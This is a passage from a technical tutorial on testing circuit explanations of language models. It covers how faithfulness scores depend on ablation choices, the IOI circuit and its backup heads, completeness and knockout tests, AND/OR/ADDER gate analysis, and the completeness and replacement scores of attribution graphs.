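4. Compute the score from the two results. The normalised formula also needs a run with everything ablated.
5. Repeat the test on prompts that played no part in finding the circuit.

The logit difference suits IOI, which has one right name and one wrong one. It works less well when there are many right answers. In the Greater-Than task, a model might have to complete the end year of a war that began in 1732, so any two-digit ending above 32 is right. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* adds up the probabilities of the right endings and subtracts the probabilities of the wrong ones. Adding up logits this way wouldn't work, because they aren't normalised.

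Other researchers compare the whole output using KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses KL for faithfulness and reports the circuit's accuracy separately. A lower score is better with KL, as with the distance measures in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, so a "faithfulness" of 0.1 could be very good or very bad depending on the formula.

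Held-out prompts matter most when the search used the faithfulness score to decide when to stop. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, starts with the 100 connections with the largest estimated effects and adds 20 at a time until the circuit's faithfulness is between 99% and 101%. Such a search stops only when the score is near 100% on the prompts that guided it, so only new prompts can test the circuit. The averages used in mean ablation should also come from separate prompts. Geng and colleagues use four separate sets of prompts for finding circuits, computing averages, scoring and a final test.

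New prompts can also change the task slightly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds a circuit on one variant of a task and scores it on the others. It warns that when a circuit does poorly on the variant it was found on, its scores on the others provide little evidence about the mechanism.

### The IOI score

Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside their circuit with averages over corrupted sentences. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit fell 0.46 short, which leaves 3.10:

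3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87

The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, which is different from picking the right name in 87% of sentences. A circuit could lose 13% of the logit difference on every sentence and still rank "Mary" above "John" every time.

This ratio doesn't subtract F(∅), but that probably matters little here, because averages over sentences about unrelated people contain little that favours Mary over John.

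Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and a few of the heads that detect repetition. It scored only 0.1 below the full model. The 87% is weak evidence that these 26 heads are the right ones, since a circuit half the size does at least as well on the same test.

### Six choices in an ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together specify an ablation.

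Granularity is how finely the researcher divides the model, for example into layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features. Wang and colleagues used heads. Miller and colleagues also separated each head's three inputs: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies.

The ablated component can be a node, an edge or a branch. Ablating a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one of them receives. A branch is a complete route from input to output. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all often takes too much compute.

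The replacement value can be zero, an average or an activation from another prompt. Some researchers add random noise to the token embeddings and use the resulting activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Researchers who use an average also have to choose how many prompts to average over.

Token positions matter because a circuit may include a head only at certain positions. The IOI circuit, for example, includes the name movers only at the end of the sentence. The researcher can ablate a name mover at every other position or leave it running at all of them.

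The last two choices are the direction of the replacement and the set of components to replace. They combine into four tests, each with a different sign of success:

| The model runs on | The researcher replaces | With activations from | If the circuit is right, the model should |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | The circuit | The corrupted sentence | Lose the behaviour |
| The corrupted sentence | The circuit | The original sentence | Regain the behaviour |
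| The original sentence | The complement | The corrupted sentence | Keep the behaviour |
| The corrupted sentence | The complement | The original sentence | Still lack the behaviour |

Faithfulness scores can come from either the second or the third test, but the third isolates the circuit better. In the second, information from the original sentence can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections that the circuit doesn't include.

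Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Researchers also have to decide which parts of the model to leave running regardless of what the circuit contains. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) leaves all the attention heads and every MLP neuron before layer 16 running, and ablates only the later neurons outside the circuit. But its fully ablated baseline removes all the heads and neurons, so an empty circuit could score well above 0 because the heads and early MLP layers would still be running.

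### How far the IOI score moves

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with different component types, replacement values and token positions. They also varied some details of the calculation. Most of the resulting scores appear only in charts, but the directions are clear:

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
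| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Ablate at all token positions, not just those outside the circuit's specified positions | Lower |
| Average over more corrupted sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |
| Use only sentences that name John first ("When John and Mary…") | Higher than with Mary first |

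The result in the first row casts the most doubt on the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, but they tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, keeping the specified positions and replacing activations with averages, the median score was well over 100%. Some other combinations of settings gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that results like these would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

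Averaging across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score by the model's can greatly change the result. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides the averages, as Wang and colleagues did, while *The Validation Gap* averages the percentages.

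Scores varied widely between prompts even when the method stayed the same. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to 0. Even the interquartile range, which covers only the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50%. A circuit with a good average score can therefore still overshoot on some sentences and fail on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

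### The ablation defines part of the task

Some of these differences can't be settled by choosing the correct ablation, because each ablation removes different information and none is the correct one. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. At each position, one of their Tracr models outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head needs the positions of the characters, which it gets through a connection from the input.

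Positions are the same in every input of this kind, so resampling replaces the position information with an identical copy, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the information, which makes the connection essential. An earlier study searched for circuits by resampling but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, and none of its three discovery methods found that whole circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the results with the resampling circuit instead and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, and all three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

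They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine a correct circuit until the researcher also specifies the ablation and the measure. In their words, "The ablation partly determines the task." For IOI, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain the choice between names. The advice about mean ablation is sound. Zero ablation is harder to interpret, because a low score could mean either that the circuit lacks a mechanism or that the ablation broke the model.

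A replacement can also push the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that helps Pythia-2.8B, a 2023 language model, recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced everything with averages, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead used activations from an athlete in a different sport, both the ablated model and the circuit were right 0% of the time. The result doesn't refute the original study, which only aimed to find where the model recalls the sport.

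Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds its circuits by resampling and then retests some of them with averages. On a task of completing Python function documentation, accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. It would have been hard to predict which circuits would remain accurate.

One precaution is to keep the circuit fixed and repeat the test with another ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments using averages instead of zeros, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same sets of heads by removing them and by patching in both directions. A result that holds across ablations depends less on one arbitrary choice. If the result changes, the researcher has to explain which ablation fits the claim.

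### Scores below 0 and above 1

Faithfulness can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Components outside the circuit may work against the behaviour, and ablating them can leave the circuit with a higher score than the full model, which puts faithfulness above 1.

Suppose we add a component S to the invented network that subtracts 1 point when active. The full model now scores 3 instead of 4. The circuit {A1, B} still scores 4, so its faithfulness is 1.33. The circuit {S} scores −1, so its faithfulness is −0.33. More worryingly, {A1} scores 3 and has a perfect faithfulness of 1, although it omits both B and S. Their effects cancel out, so the omissions don't change the score.

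If the formula subtracts F(∅), a negative score means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. In the simpler ratio that Wang and colleagues used, a negative score means that the circuit ranks the wrong name above the correct one.

Faithfulness scores slightly above 1 are common. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found circuits for 16 prompts in a model built to be easier to interpret, and with 20 neurons each, the circuits had an average faithfulness of 1.01. Much higher scores need an explanation. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied sentences that first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another, such as "After the politician signed the bill was…". It reported a score of 3.48 for a circuit of 65 learned features in Pythia-70m, a very small model. This means the circuit's logit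 difference was 3.48 times the full model's, after subtracting the ablated baseline from both.

Hanna and Mueller explain that the circuit probably lacked many features that favour the other reading of the sentence. In support of this, the score moved towards 1 when they lowered the threshold for including features, though it moved slowly and unevenly and needed many hundreds of features to get close. Their formula also averages a ratio over individual prompts, so a few small denominators could have inflated the score. A circuit of 155 features for a related type of sentence scored too low, with a faithfulness of only 0.20. Hanna and Mueller accepted that neither circuit captured the full mechanism and limited their conclusions to the most influential features.

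A high score can also come from removing interference. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared its circuit in Llama-3B with another set of heads. With every other head set to zero, this comparison set kept much of the model's accuracy and scored highest on several languages. But removing it from the intact model harmed performance far less than removing the circuit. The study suggests that the model had redundant heads, or that some of the zeroed heads had been interfering with the task.

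The target score is 1, so a circuit that scores 1.3 is no more faithful than one that scores 0.7. Wang and colleagues' difference |F(M) − F(C)| is the same for both errors, but it doesn't show whether the circuit scored too high or too low.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

The worse of two circuits may get the higher faithfulness score, even when both are tested with the same ablation and measure. Geng and colleagues tested on 14 tasks how often this happens.

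For four of the tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, the starting points were circuits that earlier researchers had identified in trained language models. These reference circuits ranged from 8 attention heads to 963 connections. The other ten tasks came from InterpBench, a collection of partly synthetic models with known computations, and their circuits had between 72 and 587 connections.

They then made rival circuits by removing some parts of a reference circuit and adding the same number from outside it. They swapped anywhere from one part to 75% of the circuit. The rivals were all the same size as the reference, so none could score better than it just by keeping more of the model.

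Geng and colleagues scored each circuit's faithfulness using KL divergence, with the sign reversed so that higher was better. They also measured how often the circuit's answer matched the full model's on 100 new prompts, even when the model was wrong. For Greater-Than, they checked whether the circuit's answer was a valid later year. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

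Resample ablation misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of rival circuits on the four language-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Mean and zero ablation both misranked more of these pairs on all 14 tasks, and zero ablation did worse than mean ablation on every task except IOI. On Greater-Than, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of them. When the reference circuit was compared with its rivals on IOI, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs, but zero ablation misranked only 3.9%.

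Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that automatic methods had found. They used ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), a refinement of EAP called EAP-IG, and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. The table gives the results on the four language-model tasks, comparing circuits of the same size from the same method:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked with resampling | Average loss in those pairs, in percentage points | Pairs misranked with averages | Pairs misranked with zeros |
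|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The loss is how much less often the higher-scoring circuit gave the right answer, judged by the second measure. Other faithfulness measures had the same problem; with resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the probability difference misranked 17.6%.

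Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation. The components that remain in the circuit receive altered inputs, and a circuit that tolerates those inputs well can score higher than one that better reproduces the model. To test this, they restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

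This is good evidence that altered inputs can cause misranking, although the search had up to 50 attempts per pair. It would be stronger with a count of how often similar restorations turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute on its own, so they don't offer restoration as a new way to score circuits.

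If faithfulness carried no information about which circuit was better, it would misrank about half of the pairs, ties aside. With resampling it misranks far fewer, and its mistakes among discovered circuits are usually small. On a task with one answer per prompt, each circuit gave 300 test answers because every prompt was run with three different replacements, so a loss of 1 percentage point is only three answers. Some mistakes were much larger. Among edited circuits on the language-model tasks, 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least 5 points.

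The second measure also depends on ablation. Geng and colleagues computed it by resampling everything outside the circuit, so the study compares two ways of scoring an ablated circuit. They found that the two scores can contradict each other, but this doesn't show that faithfulness favours the wrong mechanism, and they note that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. The rates for mean and zero ablation are even harder to interpret, because the second measure always used resampling. If each ablation defines a slightly different task, as Miller and colleagues argue, some of that disagreement is expected.

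A small difference in faithfulness is not a good reason to choose one circuit over another of the same size. The study doesn't show that a very low score is harmless, or that faithfulness can't help reject bad circuits. It also helps to compare the circuit's actual answers with the model's. The published circuit for completing Python documentation matched the model on only 34% of the new prompts, and several of the automatic methods found circuits that did slightly better.

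### Eight definitions of faithfulness

Researchers who explain a model's answer by pointing to parts of its input have a similar problem. Their explanations either give each input feature an importance score or select a few features, such as the words that supposedly led to a prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight definitions of faithfulness for these explanations in a common form. They sort them into three families:

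| Family | Definition | What a faithful explanation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Explanation infidelity | Predict how much the model's score changes when the input changes |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Give higher total importance to groups of features whose replacement changes the score more |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Select features whose removal lowers the score |
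| Dependence | AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | Rank features so that removing the top ones first lowers the score quickly |
| Dependence | PGI (prediction gap on important features) | Rank highest the features that change the prediction most when perturbed |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | Select features that keep the score high on their own |
| Retained support | Insertion AUC (area under the curve) | Rank features so that restoring the top ones first raises the score quickly |
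| Retained support | PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | Leave out only features that barely change the prediction when perturbed |

Every definition of faithfulness here uses the model's scores on altered inputs, and some compare them with its score on the original input. The definitions differ in how they alter the input, what counts as a good response and how they combine the results. Because of these differences, two definitions can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

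Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements. Researchers might have different concepts of faithfulness, they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors, or they might share a general concept that leaves important details open. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third. For example, a list of highlighted words doesn't show whether the prediction depends on those words or whether they are enough to produce it. Researchers can't test the list until they specify which of these they are claiming.

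On this view, the right definition depends on what the explanation is for. The main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect evenly gives credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors in their records, it has left out the most useful reasons.

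Shanklin and colleagues' argument is about input features, but it carries over fairly well to circuits. Ablating everything outside a circuit resembles measuring sufficiency, and ablating the circuit itself resembles measuring comprehensiveness. In the original invented network, these two tests ranked {A1, B} and {A1, A2} in opposite orders, and the right choice also depended on what the circuit was for.

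The comparison is limited because circuit ablation tests change the model's internal activations, whereas tests based on these eight definitions change only its input. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about the model's internal steps could reject all eight, but that would be a disagreement about what faithfulness means. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the kinds of explanation they studied.

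### What to report with a faithfulness score

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret or reproduce without the following information:

- the behaviour, the prompts, and whether any of those prompts helped to find the circuit
- the measure and the exact formula, including whether higher is better, whether it subtracts F(∅), and whether it divides before or after averaging
- all six ablation choices, the source and number of prompts behind the replacement values, and any parts of the model left running throughout
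- the unnormalised scores of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model
- the spread across prompts, including the worst cases
- the size of the circuit, with scores for other sizes and for random circuits of the same size
- the result under at least one other ablation, and the reason for preferring the main one

For the IOI circuit, a short version might read: "On sentences from 15 templates, the circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model (87%, dividing the averages). We ablated attention heads outside the circuit, and heads inside it at positions where the circuit doesn't use them, by replacing their outputs with averages over about seven corrupted sentences per template. We left the MLP layers running." This would show readers that the 87% applies to heads, although the researchers described the circuit as a set of connections.

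## Testing completeness

The IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87% doesn't show whether heads outside the circuit can do the same work in GPT-2 small. To look for such heads, Wang and colleagues ablated the same subset of heads, K, in both the circuit and the full model, then compared the two.

### The knockout test

The circuit and the model need the same prompts and replacement values, because otherwise the gap between their scores could come from the ablation.

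If the model scores higher than the circuit after K is removed from both, components outside the circuit are probably compensating for the loss of K. If the circuit scores higher, some components outside it probably work against the behaviour. The incompleteness score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which scored higher. Wang and colleagues showed this by plotting the two scores against each other.

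Testing all 67 million subsets of the 26 heads would take far too long, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing K. They applied all three to their circuit and to the simpler 13-head circuit, which lacks the backups:

| Search | How it chose K | 26-head circuit | 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten draws, with every subset equally likely | Small gaps | Model scored much higher than the circuit |
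| By class | Every head in one class, such as the name movers | Small gaps | Model scored much higher than the circuit |
| Greedy | Adding one head at a time to widen the gap | Gaps of up to 3.09 | Similarly large gaps |

A gap of 3.09 is 87% of the model's original logit difference, coincidentally the same percentage as the circuit's faithfulness. The worst gap could be larger, since a greedy search tries only a small share of the subsets.

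The random draws were a weak test of the larger circuit. A random subset contains 13 of the 26 heads on average, and removing that many probably ruins the behaviour in both the circuit and the model, which leaves little room for a difference between them. The four greedy sets that Wang and colleagues list contain four to seven heads, and a random draw has seven or fewer only about 1.4% of the time.

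The greedy sets were also hard to interpret. One combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could show that the circuit was incomplete, but they could not identify what was missing.

The paper describes the greedy search in two different ways. In the main text, each step tries to maximise the incompleteness score. In the pseudocode, each step draws a few candidate heads at random and adds the one whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, without checking the model. The second rule can favour a head that matters equally to the circuit and the model, even though removing it opens no gap between their scores. Anyone repeating the search would do better to maximise that gap directly.

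### Backup heads

Ablating the three name movers reduced the model's logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching on the ablated model to find which heads now affected the output directly. Most of these heads had contributed little before the ablation, so a search of the intact model could easily have missed them.

Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both names, one mostly copies "John", and one attends to the second "John". The negative name movers also contributed to the recovery, because they pushed against the right answer less strongly after the knockout, and one of them began to push towards it. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

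Including the backup heads helps the circuit keep more of its score after the same knockout. In the appendix on minimality, removing the name movers lowers the circuit's score from 2.62 to 2.11. Removing six of the backup heads as well, one after another, lowers it to 0.81.

These figures make the "small" gaps in the class test look less reassuring. A 5% drop leaves the model at about 3.4, so the gap after removing the name movers would be about 1.3. Most of that gap may have existed before the removal, because the appendix gives 2.62 for the intact circuit, rather than the 3.10 used to calculate the 87%. The two values may come from different samples or versions of the test.

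The 13-head circuit was at least as faithful as the larger one, but random and class knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. The greedy search for the worst case found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so a researcher who relied on it alone would have concluded that the 13 extra heads added nothing.

Another limitation, raised by Niels and Iván, is that the test only removes components. A researcher can't tell from a large gap which components to add, or whether adding any would help. In practice, the researcher can do what Wang and colleagues did with the name movers, which is to ablate the K that produced the gap, search the damaged model for components that now matter, add them to the circuit and test it again.

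### Ablating the whole circuit

Recent studies often use the cheaper complement test, which ablates the whole circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains (ideally none).

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used this test on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The researchers selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested them on 40 other pairs. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating it left a normalised score close to 0. A score of 0 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every component the search could have chosen, which doesn't necessarily remove all of the model's ability to do the task.

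Chen and colleagues found the complement test more stable than sampling random subsets. They ran each discovery method with five random seeds, then scored the circuits with random knockouts of two to five components. For circuits found by ACDC, five knockouts gave an average incompleteness score of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The standard deviation was still 0.6 with 30 knockouts, compared with 0.13 for the complement test. These results are a fair objection to relying on a handful of random subsets, but they don't show that the complement test is better at finding backups. It can miss a backup that depends on part of the circuit, as in the earlier variant of the invented network.

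An example from Niels and Iván shows that the result of the complement test can depend on how the model combines its parts. A model has two subtasks, each worth half a point. Component A does one of them. Component B₁ does the other and suppresses a backup, B₂, which takes over if B₁ is ablated. The circuit {A, B₁} omits the backup. In this version, the complement test catches the omission, because the model still scores half a point through B₂ after A and B₁ are ablated.

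Another version of this example differs only in that A is necessary for any score. For instance, A might detect which name is repeated, while B₁ and B₂ need that information to copy the other name.

| What the researcher runs | Each subtask earns half a point | Nothing works without A |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B₁} | 1 | 1 |
| Model with the whole circuit ablated | 0.5 | 0 |
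| Circuit with only B₁ ablated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model with only B₁ ablated | 1 | 1 |

In the changed version, the complement scores 0, so the circuit looks complete, but ablating B₁ alone opens the largest gap possible.

The same thing could easily happen with IOI. The 13-head circuit contains the S-inhibition heads, and without those heads even the 26-head circuit scores only 0.24. The backup name movers probably depend on the S-inhibition heads too. Ablating the 13-head circuit might therefore leave almost none of the behaviour, even though the circuit lacks all eight backups.

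### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The search that produces the circuit also has trouble finding backups. Chen and colleagues analyse this problem by treating the connections into a component as one of three logic gates. In an AND gate, the component affects the output only if all its inputs are active. In an OR gate, one active input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share. In the invented network, A1 and A2 form an OR gate, and an ADDER combines that pair with B.

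Removing one input (noising) turns off an AND gate but not an OR gate, because the OR gate's other input keeps it on. Restoring one input when all are ablated (denoising) turns on an OR gate but not an AND gate. An ADDER gate responds to both interventions.

| Gate | What noising recovers | What denoising recovers |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Every connection | One connection or none |
| OR | One connection or none | Every connection |
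| ADDER | Every connection | Every connection |

In the table, "one connection or none" depends on the method: ACDC and Edge Pruning recover one, while edge attribution patching (EAP) recovers none. The two-head transformer described earlier, which was an OR gate, is an example. Chen and colleagues confirmed the rest of the pattern by also running denoising and by building AND and ADDER versions of that transformer.

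One solution is to run both noising and denoising interventions and add their effects. A connection then stays in the circuit if it has an effect under either intervention, so the search can keep all the inputs to both AND and OR gates. This at most doubles the computation the search needs. Comparing the circuits found by noising alone and denoising alone also suggests which gate a connection belongs to: AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. This comparison requires the two circuits to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, many of its extra ADDER connections will be mistaken for AND connections.

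The gates also explain why small circuits tend to fail one test or another. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that scores best on the complement test includes every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate, because removing one input breaks an AND gate. To pass both tests, a circuit needs every connection from all three types of gate.

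That conclusion depends on the gates feeding directly into the output. In the modified example from Niels and Iván, B₁ and B₂ form an OR gate that feeds an AND gate with A, and {A, B₁} passes both tests without B₂. Combining noising and denoising may not help. If a method scores components one at a time, noising detects only A, and denoising detects nothing because no component works alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that greedy denoising can miss OR gates behind AND gates. They also note that their three gates leave out some relationships, such as XOR, where a component responds only when exactly one input is active.

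### What the gate experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested the analysis on GPT-2 small. They first took pairs of connections that they had labelled as AND, OR or ADDER on the IOI task, removed one or both, and measured the gate's remaining effect on the output using KL divergence:

| Gate | Both connections kept | Only the first kept | Only the second kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
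| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The numbers fit the definitions very well, but much of that fit follows from how the connections were labelled. The labels were based on how the output responded to changing one connection at a time.

Comparing the gates with the head classes of Wang and colleagues is a more independent test. The AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, induction heads needed input from both duplicate-token heads and previous-token heads. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This is what we would expect if OR gates connect backups.

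The main experiment compared circuits with equal numbers of connections on three tasks: IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task in which the model chooses between words like "themselves" and "herself". Chen and colleagues removed each circuit from the model and measured the accuracy that remained. The IOI results for two circuit sizes were as follows, with lower accuracy meaning a more complete circuit:

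| Method | Connections removed | Found by noising | Found by denoising | Found by both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| EAP | 100 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Edge Pruning | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ACDC | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The combined circuits did best in every row, and EAP gained the most, as expected for the method that misses OR gates entirely. But denoising alone achieved most of the improvement in five of the six rows. Faithfulness is a stronger reason to combine noising and denoising, because the denoising circuits lacked AND connections and so were less faithful. Averaged over the three methods, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits.

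None of these circuits is complete in an absolute sense. With 1,000 connections removed, the model still got at least a quarter of the IOI answers right. The experiment also used only the complement test, so it could have missed backups that depend on something in the circuit.

Chen and colleagues' findings also appear to conflict with the original IOI study. They found that the three name movers feed the output through an ADDER gate, so each should make its own contribution, but the original study found that ablating all three heads reduced the model's performance by only 5%. Both results could be right, because the two studies removed different things. When only the connection from a name mover to the output is cut, later heads still receive the name mover's normal signal, so they may not compensate. Ablating the whole head changes what they receive. Researchers looking for backups should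 therefore ablate whole components as well as single connections.

### The completeness score of an attribution graph

Attribution graphs also have a "completeness score", but it measures something different: how much of the influence in the graph comes from features and input tokens, which researchers can inspect, rather than from error nodes, which they can't. Calculating the score doesn't involve ablation.

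Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out the formula, which they take from Ameisen and colleagues. It first converts every influence to its absolute size and scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. Then:

completeness = Σ B(v) f(v) / Σ B(v)

Here f(v) is the share of node v's input that doesn't come from error nodes, and B(v) is v's total influence on the output, direct and through other nodes. The sums cover the features and the output, which has a weight of 1. The score is therefore a weighted average of how well the graph accounts for each node's immediate inputs.

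The related replacement score follows the influence all the way back:

replacement = Σ B(e), summed over the input tokens e

All influence on the output starts at either an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that starts at input tokens and so reaches the output only through features.

The replacement score is usually much lower than the completeness score, because errors build up along a path. Suppose a chain of four features connects the input to the output, and each feature, as well as the output, gets 90% of its input from the previous step and 10% from an error node. The completeness score is then 0.9, while the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

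Zhuo and colleagues report a similar difference in real graphs. In November 2026, they compared four designs of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 36 layers. The designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Per-Layer TopK, for example, allows ten features per token in each layer, while Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest features per token from anywhere in the model. The scores are averages over 100 prompts, all of which the model completed correctly:

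| Design | Active features per token | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.902 | 0.617 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 0.889 | 0.578 |

Even with the best design, about 38% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes. The completeness score of 0.902 makes the result look much better, so a report that gives only one of the two scores should give the replacement score. The completeness scores also barely differ between designs, and the table has no error bars.

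A higher replacement score doesn't always mean more accurate features. JumpReLU had the second-highest score of the four but reproduced the MLP outputs least well, leaving 32% of their variance unexplained, compared with 27% for Cross-Layer TopK. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to JumpReLU's larger number of active features, which give influence more routes through the graph.

Scores from different models aren't comparable either. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but both models are much smaller than Qwen3-8B.

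Neither score can rule out backup features, which become active only when another feature fails. The graph has nodes only for features that were active on the prompt, so an inactive backup is left out without lowering either score. A graph could score 1 on both measures and still lead to a wrong prediction about the effect of suppressing one of its features. To check for backups, the researcher has to suppress the feature in the original model and see whether others take over. Researchers also usually prune a graph before reading it, so the scores for the full graph don't apply to the version they read.

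### Choosing a test

Niels and Iván point out that people can reasonably disagree about whether a circuit should include backup heads at all. It depends on what the researcher wants to claim:

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| These components are enough to produce the behaviour | Faithfulness; the circuit doesn't need the backups |
| Ablating these components switches the behaviour off | The complement test, with the same ablation that people will use in practice |
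| The circuit contains every component that can do the job | A search over subsets, including single components, whole classes and a greedy search |
| The circuit predicts what the model will do after a particular edit | The knockout test, with K set to the components that the edit changes |
| Two components back each other up | Ablating each one alone, then both together |
| Features account for most of the influence on this answer | The graph's replacement and completeness scores |

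The complement test is still a sensible first check of whether a circuit is complete, because it takes little compute. If much of the behaviour survives without the circuit, some other part of the model can produce it, so the circuit is incomplete and the researcher doesn't need a longer search to show this. If little survives, the researcher should try smaller knockouts, starting with the components that seem most likely to have backups. In IOI, these were the heads that write the answer, and their backups showed up only when the heads that the answer-writing heads depend on stayed active.

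A good result from a subset search means only that none of the subsets tried produced a large gap. Researchers should report how many subsets they tried, how they chose them, and the largest gap, along with the two scores used to calculate it. The 26-head circuit failed only the greedy search, so it would have passed if that search had been left out.

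## Testing sensitivity to pruning

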